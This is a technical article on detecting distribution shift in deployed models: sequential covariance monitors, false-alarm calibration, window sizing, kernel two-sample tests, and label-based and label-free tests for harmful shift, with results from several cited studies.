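$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\Bigl|\sum_{j=1}^{i} z_j\Bigr| > c\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

For large samples, c = 1.33 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% however long the monitor runs, so the operator doesn't have to divide that 5% among repeated checks. This works because, without a shift, the sum behaves like a random walk. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the limit grows linearly. With n = 300, the sum must exceed 25 after 30 inputs, or 46 after 300, to raise an alarm.

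The theory assumes that inputs are independent over time and have zero mean, and that the whitened features are independent of one another and don't have very heavy tails. Because the method doesn't center the growing batch, a shift in the mean can also cause an alarm. The reference needs more samples than features.

Bao and colleagues ran simulations with 100 features, 150 reference samples and an initial batch of 150 samples. With $\log(1+\rho)$, the function they recommend, the false-alarm rate was 6.3% for Gaussian data and 8.9% for a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, against a target of 5%. With $\rho^2$, it was 12% to 16%. When all variances rose by 10% shortly after monitoring began, the log version took 54 inputs on average to raise an alarm. It took 76 when the same change came 200 inputs later, because the growing batch then contained more data from before the change.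 A 50% rise took only 10 to 13 inputs to detect.

These delays are much shorter than the bootstrap test's, but the two simulations are not comparable. A rise in 100 variances provides far more evidence per input than a rise in 10, and the false-alarm rates differ.

The simulated changes also favor the method because they all raise the average relative eigenvalue. Even the change in correlation doubles every variance too, and the delay hardly depends on how strong the correlation is. If the average stays at 1, the theory predicts much longer delays, and the version with $f(\rho) = \rho$ fails. The simulations don't include such a case, but the example with relative eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, in which only the correlation changed, is one.

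In another simulation, with 50 features, the log version detected a 10% rise in all variances 99% of the time, after an average of 82 inputs. The method in *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks* (Li and Li, 2019) detected it 33% of the time, after an average of 402. Unlike the log version, however, that method allows for dependence between successive inputs.

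Bao and colleagues also applied their monitor to 30 volatile American stocks, and it raised an alarm on February 10, 2020, shortly before the COVID-19 crash. This single alarm is weak evidence that the monitor works, because the reference data covered only 40 days. With so few samples, relative eigenvalues can reach 62 even when nothing has changed.

### Overlapping windows and the average run length

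Many operators find it easier to say how often they can tolerate a false alarm than to plan a monitoring period. The average run length is the average time until the first false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a false alarm rate of α, the average run length is 1/α tests. A daily test that raises one false alarm a year on average therefore needs an α of 1/365, or about 0.27%.

The average run length no longer equals 1/α when a sliding window moves forward by one input at a time, because successive windows share nearly all their data. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, showed this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a single normally distributed feature. They set α to 1/1,000, aiming for an average run length of 1,000 inputs. The actual average was about 11,000 with windows of 100 inputs and about 72,000 with windows of 500. The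 thresholds were much stricter than intended, so the monitor would also have been slower to detect a real shift.

*Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) warns that overlapping windows make false alarms worse. Both observations are correct, because the comparisons differ. At the same threshold, separate windows of 100 would raise a false alarm about once per 100,000 inputs. Sliding the window therefore causes about nine times as many false alarms per input, although it runs 100 times as many tests.

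The alarm threshold can be set by simulating the monitor's actual schedule. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) uses simulations based on the reference data to set thresholds that vary over time, which keeps the false-alarm rate constant and the average run length at its target. A simpler method for a planned monitoring period is to simulate many complete streams without a shift, record the highest value of the measure in each, and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold.

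Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid simulation altogether. Before each input arrives, their monitor uses past inputs to choose a score that should be higher after a shift. It then computes $r_t$, the new input's score minus the average score of a set of normal inputs, and updates a running total:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0,$$

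where $\lambda_t$ is a small positive number, also chosen in advance. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Without a shift, $r_t$ averages about zero, so M grows by about 1 per input on average, and the average time to reach 1,000 is at least about 1,000 inputs. If a shift makes the second factor 1.05 each time, M gets from zero to 1,000 in 80 inputs.

The guarantee is exact only as the set of normal inputs becomes very large, but Zhou and colleagues found that 30 were enough in their experiments. A covariance monitor could score each input by its squared coordinate along the direction in which recent inputs seem to have gained the most variance. The score would need a cap because the method requires bounded scores. Their experiments used text and images and did not test this score.

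### Choosing the window length

Suppose a monitor tracks the variance of Gaussian inputs along one direction chosen in advance, using non-overlapping windows, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 inputs. If a shift begins at the start of a window, the average detection delay is the window length divided by the probability of detecting the shift in each window.

| Window length | Alarm if the ratio exceeds | 50% rise: detected per window | 50% rise: average delay | 20% rise: detected per window | 20% rise: average delay |
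|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.80 | 16% | 320 | 1% | 3,800 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 49% | 210 | 5% | 2,100 |
| 200 | 1.31 | 90% | 220 | 17% | 1,200 |
| 400 | 1.20 | 99.9% | 400 | 50% | 800 |
| 800 | 1.12 | 100% | 800 | 90% | 890 |

Windows of 100 or 200 are best for detecting a 50% rise, even though windows of 100 miss it about half the time. Windows of 400 are best for a 20% rise. The operator therefore has to decide which shifts matter most, or run two window lengths and divide the budget between them.

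Çadırcı and Singull propose a similar rule. The operator specifies a change worth detecting and simulates the chance π that a window of length k detects it. Reaching a detection probability β then takes

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\beta)}{\log(1-\pi)} \right\rceil$$

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the best length is the one with the smallest k × m. The formula treats the windows as independent after the change. In their third scenario, the Bhattacharyya distance had a 21% chance of detection per window of 50, so a detection probability of 90% takes ten windows, or 500 inputs.

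### Correlated inputs

All the calculations so far assume independent inputs. Suppose instead that each value of a feature is 0.8 times the previous value plus fresh Gaussian noise. A variance estimated from 400 of these inputs is only as precise as one estimated from 88 independent inputs, so its relative standard error is 15% instead of 7%. A threshold meant to produce false alarms in 0.1% of windows would produce them in about 7%. Setting the threshold on shuffled data causes the same error, because shuffling removes the dependence between neighboring inputs.

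A detector can do well in tests on artificial data and still raise constant false alarms in deployment, where successive samples may be correlated. *CaDrift* (2026) reports that three popular generators of drifting data streams, RandomRBF, SEAConcepts and Sine, produce no such correlation.

*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tests two corrections for dependence between values over time. The first replaces the usual variance of the monitored statistic with a larger one that accounts for the dependence. The second predicts each value from earlier ones and monitors only the prediction errors, which works better when the dependence is strong. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) accounts for the dependence in the test itself, and on network traffic this test detected more changes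 than monitoring prediction errors did.

A covariance monitor that uses prediction errors can miss a shift. In the example above, if the fresh noise has variance 1, the feature has variance 2.78. If the factor then rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the feature's variance almost doubles, to 5.26, but the variance of the old prediction rule's errors rises only from 1 to 1.05.

### Thresholds from normal operation

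The most direct way to account for dependence and heavy tails is to set the threshold from real windows. The operator takes past windows of normal operation, in their original order, computes the chosen measure for each against the same reference that the monitor will use, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of these values. This also accounts for errors in that reference.

The number of normal windows limits how precisely an operator can estimate the false alarm rate. If a threshold produces no false alarms in 200 independent normal windows, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%, which could still mean several false alarms a year with daily tests.

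Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, propose another test that uses many small batches. They measure the distance from each training batch to a normal batch and to a new batch, then test whether the two sets of distances differ on average. In a simulation with 100 features and 100 batches of 100 observations, a version based on the KL divergence missed only 5% of shifts in which every correlation rose from 0 to 0.05. The test assumes independent batches, so it does not solve the problem of correlated inputs.

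Block resampling produces more windows from the same data. The operator cuts the normal data into blocks of consecutive inputs, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them to fill a window. Inputs within a block keep their order and extreme values, so the artificial windows have realistic dependence and tails. Çadırcı and Singull suggest block resampling as the next step for their procedure because the financial returns they study are neither Gaussian nor independent.

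The blocks must be much longer than the time over which inputs stay correlated. With the factor of 0.8, the correlation between two inputs falls below 1% after 21 steps, so blocks of 100 or more should be adequate. Traffic with a daily cycle may need blocks of whole days. But resampling cannot reproduce conditions that are missing from the data. If all the normal recordings come from 20 cameras, resampling will not show how much recordings from another camera would differ.

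### Daily patterns and user groups

Expected changes in the data can cause false alarms. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that identifies skin lesions in a clinic where patients' ages vary over the day. The model can handle every age group because the training data include all ages, but a batch from any one hour can still trigger an alarm because it differs from the training data as a whole.

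Separate references for different hours or user groups solve this, as in the earlier example of day and night, but each reference then has fewer samples. Suppose the operator has 10,000 reference samples with 100 features and uses batches of 400. With a single reference, relative eigenvalues reach 2.32 when nothing has changed. With separate references for day and night, they reach only 2.39. With a reference for each hour, each has only 417 samples, and the upper limit rises to 4.75.

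If the operator knows the patients' ages, they can also rebuild the reference for each batch by drawing stored inputs in the same age proportions as the batch. The comparison then excludes differences that the age mix explains. Cobb and Van Looveren recommend a more general test that conditions on any context the operator chooses. Matching on age would hide a permanent change in the age mix, so the operator should track the age proportions separately.

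## Changes that a global covariance misses, and alarms that do not matter

A test on the covariance cannot detect a change that leaves the covariance the same, however well its threshold is set, and some such changes ruin a model's accuracy. The covariance can also change a great deal without the model making more errors.

A model with one feature and two classes illustrates most of these cases. The feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, and its mean is −2 in class A and +2 in class B. The model predicts B whenever the feature is above zero, and it errs on 2.3% of inputs.

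### Changes in the mean

Suppose 80% of inputs belong to class A in the reference data but only 20% in deployment. The feature's mean rises from −1.2 to +1.2. If p is the share of class A, the variance is 1 + 16p(1 − p), which is 3.56 for both mixes.

The same can happen with many features. If both classes have the same covariance matrix W, the global covariance is

$$C = W + p(1-p)\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top ,$$

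and swapping p with 1 − p changes nothing. Centering each batch on its own mean removes the only trace of the shift.

A gradual reversal of the class shares is visible for a while, because the variance rises to 5 at a 50:50 mix, 40% above normal, before falling back to 3.56. An operator could see the alarm clear by itself and conclude that the data had returned to normal, when the class shares had reversed.

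The reversal harms a model that has learned the class proportions in the training data. With 80% of inputs in class A, the best cut is at 0.35 instead of zero, and it misclassifies 1.7% of inputs. After the reversal, the same cut misclassifies 4.1%.

The standard check is Hotelling's two-sample test, which compares the two means relative to the pooled covariance S of reference and batch:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0)^\top S^{-1} (\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0) .$$

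With 10,000 reference inputs and a batch of 400, T² is above 600 in this example, while the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 3.8. If the shift were only from 80:20 to 75:25, T² would exceed that threshold a little over half the time.

Testing for changes in the mean cannot replace monitoring the covariance. Kuncheva and Faithfull compared Hotelling's test with their own clustering-based change score on windows of 100 simulated inputs with five features. Hotelling's test was better at detecting a shifted mean, but their score was better at detecting changed variances and random linear mixing of the features.

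A single matrix can also hold both kinds of information. Vishwakarma and Moosath (2026), in *A Tractable Pseudo-Metric on Non-Parametric Exponential Statistical Manifolds via SPD Geometry*, build a general method that includes this case. It puts a 1 in front of each input's features and averages the products of all pairs of entries:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \bar{x}^\top \\ \bar{x} & S+\bar{x}\bar{x}^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

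The distance between two such matrices has the same form as Bookstein's log distance. This new distance is 1.70 for the reversed class shares, whereas the log distance between the two covariances is zero. The operator can set its threshold by permutation, shuffling the inputs between reference and batch many times and recomputing the distance each time. The method still cannot distinguish two distributions that share every moment it compares.

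### Class structure

Now suppose both classes are equally common, their means move from ±2 to ±1, and the variance inside each class rises from 1 to 4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | −2 and +2 | −1 and +1 |
| Variance inside each class | 1 | 4 |
| Overall mean | 0 | 0 |
| Overall variance | 5 | 5 |
| Error of the cut at zero | 2.3% | 30.9% |

The classes now overlap heavily, and the model makes about 14 times as many errors. Neither the mean test nor the global covariance shows any change, because the smaller distance between the classes exactly offsets the larger spread within them.

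Splitting the covariance into two parts reveals it. Following Janiak and colleagues, let $p_k$ be the share of inputs in class k, $m_k$ their mean and $W_k$ their covariance, computed with a divisor equal to the number of inputs, and let $m$ be the overall mean. Then

$$S_w = \sum_k p_k W_k, \qquad S_b = \sum_k p_k\,(m_k - m)(m_k - m)^\top .$$

The within-class covariance $S_w$ measures the spread of inputs around their class means, and the between-class covariance $S_b$ measures the spread of the class means. They add up to the global covariance. In the example, $S_w$ rises from 1 to 4 while $S_b$ falls from 4 to 1. Every measure described so far can compare either part with its own reference.

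Deployment data have no labels, so the monitor has to assign the classes itself. It can use the model's predictions, or it can choose the class with the nearest mean, as in the Mahalanobis scores that Janiak and colleagues study. Kuncheva and Faithfull's change score needs no class labels, even in the reference data. It sorts the reference window into three clusters, then averages the squared distance from each new input to the nearest cluster center, scaled by the covariance inside the clusters.

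Assigned classes weaken the signal because the model's errors put some inputs in the wrong group. If the monitor assigns classes by the cut at zero, $S_w$ rises from 0.93 to 1.79, compared with 1 to 4 with true labels. This 92% increase is still easy to detect with a few hundred inputs. The starting value is below 1 because a few inputs are misassigned even in normal data, so the operator should assign classes in the reference data by the same rule, even if true labels are available there.

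Estimating $S_w$ and $S_b$ with many classes requires large batches. With 400 inputs in 100 classes, each class mean is computed from only about four inputs and lies too close to them, so $S_w$ is 25% too small on average and $S_b$ is too large. Measuring deviations from the stored reference class means avoids this bias, but a shift in the class means then also increases the measured within-class spread.

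Pooling can also hide opposite changes. If the variance of one class rises from 1 to 1.5 and that of an equally common class falls from 1 to 0.5, $S_w$ is still 1. A model with only a few classes can have a separate reference covariance for each.

### Separate references for genuine and fake speech

The deepfake-speech monitor by Prokeš and colleagues has such references. It scores single recordings rather than batches, but its way of assigning classes would also work for a covariance monitor. The class depends on which of the two references the recording is close to:

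| | Close to the fake reference | Far from the fake reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the genuine reference** | Ambiguous, send to review | Known genuine |
| **Far from the genuine reference** | Known fake | Novel, send to review |

The detector's decision applies only to recordings in the two "known" groups. Depending on the detector, the monitor raised alerts for 58% to 91% of recordings from In-the-Wild, a collection meant to resemble real use.

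Prokeš and colleagues focus on fakes that the system accepts as genuine without an alert. One detector accepted 59.4% of the fakes from an older benchmark, and the monitor reduced this to 0.15%. This is weak evidence that the monitor is useful, because it sent 99.7% of all recordings in that benchmark to review. Another detector accepted 61.7% of the In-the-Wild fakes, and the monitor reduced this to 0.02%. This result is more informative because the monitor left about a fifth of the recordings to the detector, which judged nearly all of them correctly.

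Some of the improvement may come from a badly placed decision threshold. All the detectors used a threshold of 0.5, at which one of them accepted 32.3% of the fakes from its own benchmark. Its error rate would have been 3.6% at the threshold that makes both kinds of error equally common.

The alert rate also barely changed during a serious shift. When one detector trained on the older benchmark was applied to the newer one, its error rate at the balanced cut-off rose from 1.4% to 17.5%, but the alert rate went from 21.0% to 20.3%. Many genuine recordings had shifted away from the genuine reference and into the region of known fakes, where the monitor raised no alert about the detector's wrong verdicts. The share of recordings with a wrong verdict and no alert rose from 0.2% to 3.4%.

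Tracking the share of recordings in each of the four groups might have revealed this movement, but without labels an operator could not tell the movement from a real increase in fakes. Comparing each group's mean and covariance with its reference would provide further evidence, but the experiments did not include this comparison.

### The shape of the distribution

A standard normal variable and a fair coin that gives +1 or −1 both have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature could switch from the first distribution to the second if its sensor stopped giving continuous readings and began reporting only "high" or "low". The measures based on means and covariances would all stay at their normal values.

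Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that every distribution with nonzero variance shares its mean and covariance with a different distribution. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, the proof replaces the coordinate along each principal direction with a coin flip between plus and minus one standard deviation.

Kurtosis, which depends on fourth powers, distinguishes the coin from the normal variable. For several features, Mardia's version is the average of the squared Mahalanobis distance, squared again:

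$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[(x_i-\bar{x})^\top S^{-1}(x_i-\bar{x})\bigr]^2 .$$

Mardia's kurtosis is about d(d + 2) for d Gaussian features, which gives 3 for the normal variable. For the coin, it is 1. A monitor that already estimates κ, the measure of heavy tails from earlier, has nearly the same information.

Two different distributions can also have the same kurtosis. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, Kaleche (2026) constructs a ring that has the same mean, covariance and kurtosis as a filled disk once it is scaled to the same variance.

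A kernel two-sample test is more general. It gives each pair of inputs a similarity between 0 and 1, such as

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and adds the average similarity within the reference to the average within the batch, then subtracts twice the average between them. The result, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is zero only if the distributions are identical. The number σ, called the bandwidth, sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

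Whether the test works can depend on the bandwidth. For the normal variable and the coin, the squared MMD is 0.37 with a bandwidth of 0.25, 0.04 with a bandwidth of 1, and 0.00001 with a bandwidth of 4. With a few hundred inputs, the last value would be far below the sampling noise.

### Kaleche's experiments on text embeddings

Kaleche tested how much this blind spot matters for embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent texts. The experiments used windows of 200 embeddings from two collections, newsgroup posts and press articles.

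When Kaleche reduced the variety of the texts in a window or injected unusual embeddings, the ordinary difference between covariance matrices detected the change with an AUROC of 1.00. Kaleche then applied a linear correction to the windows with reduced variety, which restored their original mean and covariance exactly. The AUROC of the covariance difference fell to between 0.54 and 0.66, close to guessing, while kurtosis still reached 1.00.

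In a harder test, an optimizer changed the data while keeping the mean, covariance, kurtosis and nearest-neighbor distances at their normal values. The table compares the checks in both tests.

| Check | Detected with moments restored, at 1% false alarms | AUROC against the optimizer | Time per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance difference | Not reported | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Nearest-neighbor distances | 64% | 0.61 | 0.46 ms |
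| Kurtosis | 100% | 0.61 | 0.04 ms |
| Distribution of Mahalanobis distances | 100% | 0.95 | 0.15 ms |
| Gaussian kernel, well-chosen bandwidth | 100% | 1.00 | 1.01 ms |

With the bandwidth set to the median distance between inputs, a common default, the kernel test's AUROC on the windows with restored moments was only 0.60. It rose to 1.00 with a quarter of that bandwidth or less. Kaleche also used the optimizer to try to evade the kernel test. The test still detected the change, and the optimization altered the covariance so much that the covariance difference detected it too. Kaleche tried only one optimizer with one computing budget, so a stronger adversary might succeed.

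A theorem in the paper explains why low-order moments can miss small features. On data between −1 and 1, any test built from polynomials needs a degree of at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/f)}{2\varepsilon}$$

to be certain of revealing a feature of width ε that contains a fraction f of the data. For a cluster of width 0.1 with 5% of the data, the degree is at least 15. A covariance has degree 2. The theorem gives only a minimum, and the ring shows that a test of sufficient degree can still fail.

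The best bandwidth was close to the size of the changed feature, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 runs. An operator does not know that size in advance, and Kaleche's method for estimating it from the data overshot by a factor of 1.6 to 3. Halving the estimate worked partly because two errors offset each other. Testing at several bandwidths and dividing the false-alarm budget among them seems safer. The experiments covered only text embeddings with up to 1,024 features, which Kaleche usually reduced to about nine dimensions before testing.

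These results suggest that covariance monitoring misses few accidental shifts. The covariance difference failed only after a correction designed to defeat it, and a broken sensor or a new group of users is unlikely to preserve every variance and covariance by chance. An adversary who knows the monitor could preserve them deliberately, and kurtosis alone isn't enough to detect such an attack.

### Noise images that score better than photographs

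Chen demonstrated the same weakness in the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their internal features matched those of real ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their distance from the photographs was 24.7, which was better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs.

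The real photographs score high because of sampling error, since 512 images are far too few for 2,048 features. The noise images avoided this error because Chen fitted them to the same sample used for scoring. A fairer comparison uses independent samples from an artificial distribution with the same true mean and covariance as the real features. With 2,000 samples, the distance was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for real ones, and with 25,000 it was 2.00 and 1.99. The larger sample reduced the error, but the distance still did not distinguish the artificial features from the real ones.

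Chen's remedy, ZID, measures the similarity of all pairs of inputs in three ways, two of them with Gaussian kernels of different bandwidths. For each measure, it totals the similarities within the reference and within the batch. The combined total responds mainly to shifts in location, and the difference between the two totals responds mainly to changes in spread. ZID combines the six results so that one large value is enough to raise the score, and sets the threshold by permutation.

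To compare the measures, Chen applied mild and severe versions of eight changes to image features, using samples of 200 images with 128 features each. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the severe version scored at least as high as the mild one. Guessing would give 50%. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares moments only up to the third.

| Change | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
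| Shift of the mean | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Less spread in every direction | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| New linear relations between features | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New nonlinear relations | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| Skewness | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Kurtosis | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Two clusters with the original mean and covariance | 55% | 59% | 83% |
| Features outside their normal region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

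In the rows from nonlinear relations to the two clusters, Chen restored the mean and covariance, so FID could not detect the shifts. FID also failed on reduced spread, even though the covariance does change there. With so few samples, shrinking the data also shrinks the sampling noise that inflates the distance, so the score can fall as the shift gets worse. Comparing total variance would probably work better in this case. KID did poorly on skewness even though it includes third moments, so a score that is sensitive to a shift in principle may still detect it poorly in practice.

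ZID was not always the best test. When Chen removed two of the ten classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, FID detected the change 93% of the time and ZID 85%. The covariance contains much of the information about an ordinary change like this one.

The experiments used fixed sets of images, not a stream of deployment data, and the test assumes that inputs are independent. With the 499 permutations that Chen mostly used, the smallest possible p-value is 0.2%. The earlier monitoring plan allowed a false-alarm rate of only 0.025% per window, so it would need at least 3,999 permutations for every window.

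Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found that detectors fitted to an example of shifted data mostly learn to recognize that example. On image models trained on CIFAR-100, a linear detector fitted to the full features reached an average AUROC of 0.945 on new images from the unfamiliar collection used to fit it. On other unfamiliar collections it reached 0.747, worse than the 0.808 of a score with no fitting. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection caused no such loss. It is therefore probably safe to tune one bandwidth of such a check on example data, but not to train a whole detector on one example.

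### Small groups in a large batch

A shift that affects few inputs can be hard to see in statistics averaged over the whole batch. Suppose one of 50 clinics installs a new scanner that moves its images by three standard deviations along one direction. In a batch of 400, this affects eight images. If the model gets all eight wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, but it is useless for that clinic.

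The batch mean moves by 0.06 standard deviations, barely more than its standard error of 0.05. The variance along the direction rises by about 18%. This increase is below the limit of roughly 25% for a monitor that tracks 100 directions, and far below the 50% needed to show up in the largest eigenvalue of 100 equal-variance features.

If the operator records which clinic sent each image, testing each clinic separately solves the problem. The mean of the eight images differs from the clinic's normal mean by 8.5 standard errors. Variances need more data, because a variance estimated from eight images has a relative standard error of 53%. The monitor can collect a small group's images over several windows before comparing covariances.

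Changes in unknown groups are harder to detect. Scoring each input separately helps if the affected images are extreme, but here their squared Mahalanobis distance over 100 features would rise only from about 100 to 109, when the usual standard deviation is 14. Kernel tests with a small bandwidth can reveal a group whose members are unusually similar to one another, such as identical frames from a frozen camera. In Kaleche's experiments on bandwidth, the altered group was a tight cluster that made up as little as 3% of a window, or six embeddings out of 200.

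### Concept drift

A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect pure concept drift, however harmful. If the correct labels of classes A and B were swapped while the inputs stayed the same, the model's error would rise from 2.3% to 97.7% without triggering an alarm.

Labeling a small random sample of inputs can reveal the change. Suppose the operator obtains correct labels for 100 random inputs each week and raises an alarm if the model got at least seven wrong. At the normal error rate of 2.3%, a false alarm occurs in about 1% of weeks. If the error rate rises to 10%, the check detects the increase in 88% of weeks. If it rises to 5%, the check detects it in 23% of weeks, so detecting smaller increases reliably requires more labels or several weeks of evidence.

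### Real shifts that do no harm

If the class means move from ±2 to ±4, the global variance rises from 5 to 17, and any covariance monitor would raise an alarm. But the error of the cut at zero falls from 2.3% to 0.003%, because the classes are further apart.

Kuncheva and Faithfull warn that a detected change need not increase a classifier's error. When they shuffled the values of random features, the correlation between their change score and the classifier's accuracy was −0.94 on handwritten digits but only −0.16 on spam emails, even when they computed the score from the low-variance directions. A high score on the email data was therefore a poor indicator of whether the classifier was failing. The relationship tended to be more reliable for datasets with several classes of similar size.

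*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports the same problem for models that make predictions from tables. On four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, accuracy fell by less than the study's limit for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. But all five general shift detectors, among them a Mahalanobis score and a kernel test, separated the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Accuracy depends only on how much of the data lies where the model errs, so a shift among inputs that the model classifies correctly does not change it.

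Some alarms are caused by real but harmless changes in the data. Raising the threshold enough to remove them would also hide harmful shifts of the same size. After an alarm, labeling 100 random inputs from the new batch would show whether the error rate has risen substantially.

### Tests aimed at harmful shift

Several researchers have tried to test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should ignore shifts that barely affect performance. Their tests raise an alarm when the model's error rate, or another measure of risk, has increased significantly, and can be run continuously without extra false alarms. The tests need correct labels from deployment.

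Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed a test without labels, called Detectron. Its idea is that a model's answers are trustworthy where the training data leave little room for a different answer. The test works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model to classify the training data correctly but to disagree with the deployed model on the new batch. The weights make one correct training example count for more than disagreement on the entire batch.
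2. Remove the inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Use up to five classifiers in all.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure on many normal batches of the same size, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of them.

A classifier can hardly disagree with the deployed model on new inputs that resemble the training data without also getting training examples wrong, but it can easily disagree on inputs where the training data barely constrain its predictions.

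The next table gives the detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The Detectron column uses a variant that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are instead of counting disagreements. The last column uses a score based on Mahalanobis distances.

| Shift | Batch size | Detectron | Best other method | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 10 | 97% | 42% | 16% |
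| | 50 | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | 10 | 45% | 15% | 11% |
| | 50 | 100% | 98% | 66% |
| New photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | 10 | 35% | 33% | 5% |
| | 50 | 92% | 74% | 4% |

Detectron's advantage on small batches is large for the hospital and heart data. A covariance matrix of many features is almost useless when estimated from only ten inputs, while Detectron also uses the labeled training data.

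All three shifts reduced accuracy, so these results do not show that Detectron raises no alarm when a shift is harmless. Easy disagreement shows only that the training data do not determine the answer, and the deployed model may still be right. The test requires a lot of computation because each calibration round trains several classifiers. The 100 rounds that Ginsberg and colleagues used are enough for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but not for the much lower rates that frequent monitoring requires. Detectron works only for classifiers, and it can miss harmful shifts if the model type is poorly suited to the task.

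*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach by using a second model to predict the first model's errors when labels are missing. Under pure concept drift, this second model would receive the same inputs as before and predict the same errors, so it could not detect the harm.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) bases its alarm on the model's average loss since monitoring began. This average can react slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 2% for 100 weeks and then 10% for ten weeks, the average rises only to 2.7%.

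*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts online to mild covariate shift instead of ignoring it. The method raises an alarm for harmful changes, then diagnoses them as either extreme covariate shift or a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The same paper criticizes all these methods for not connecting an alarm to a decision about what the operator should do next.
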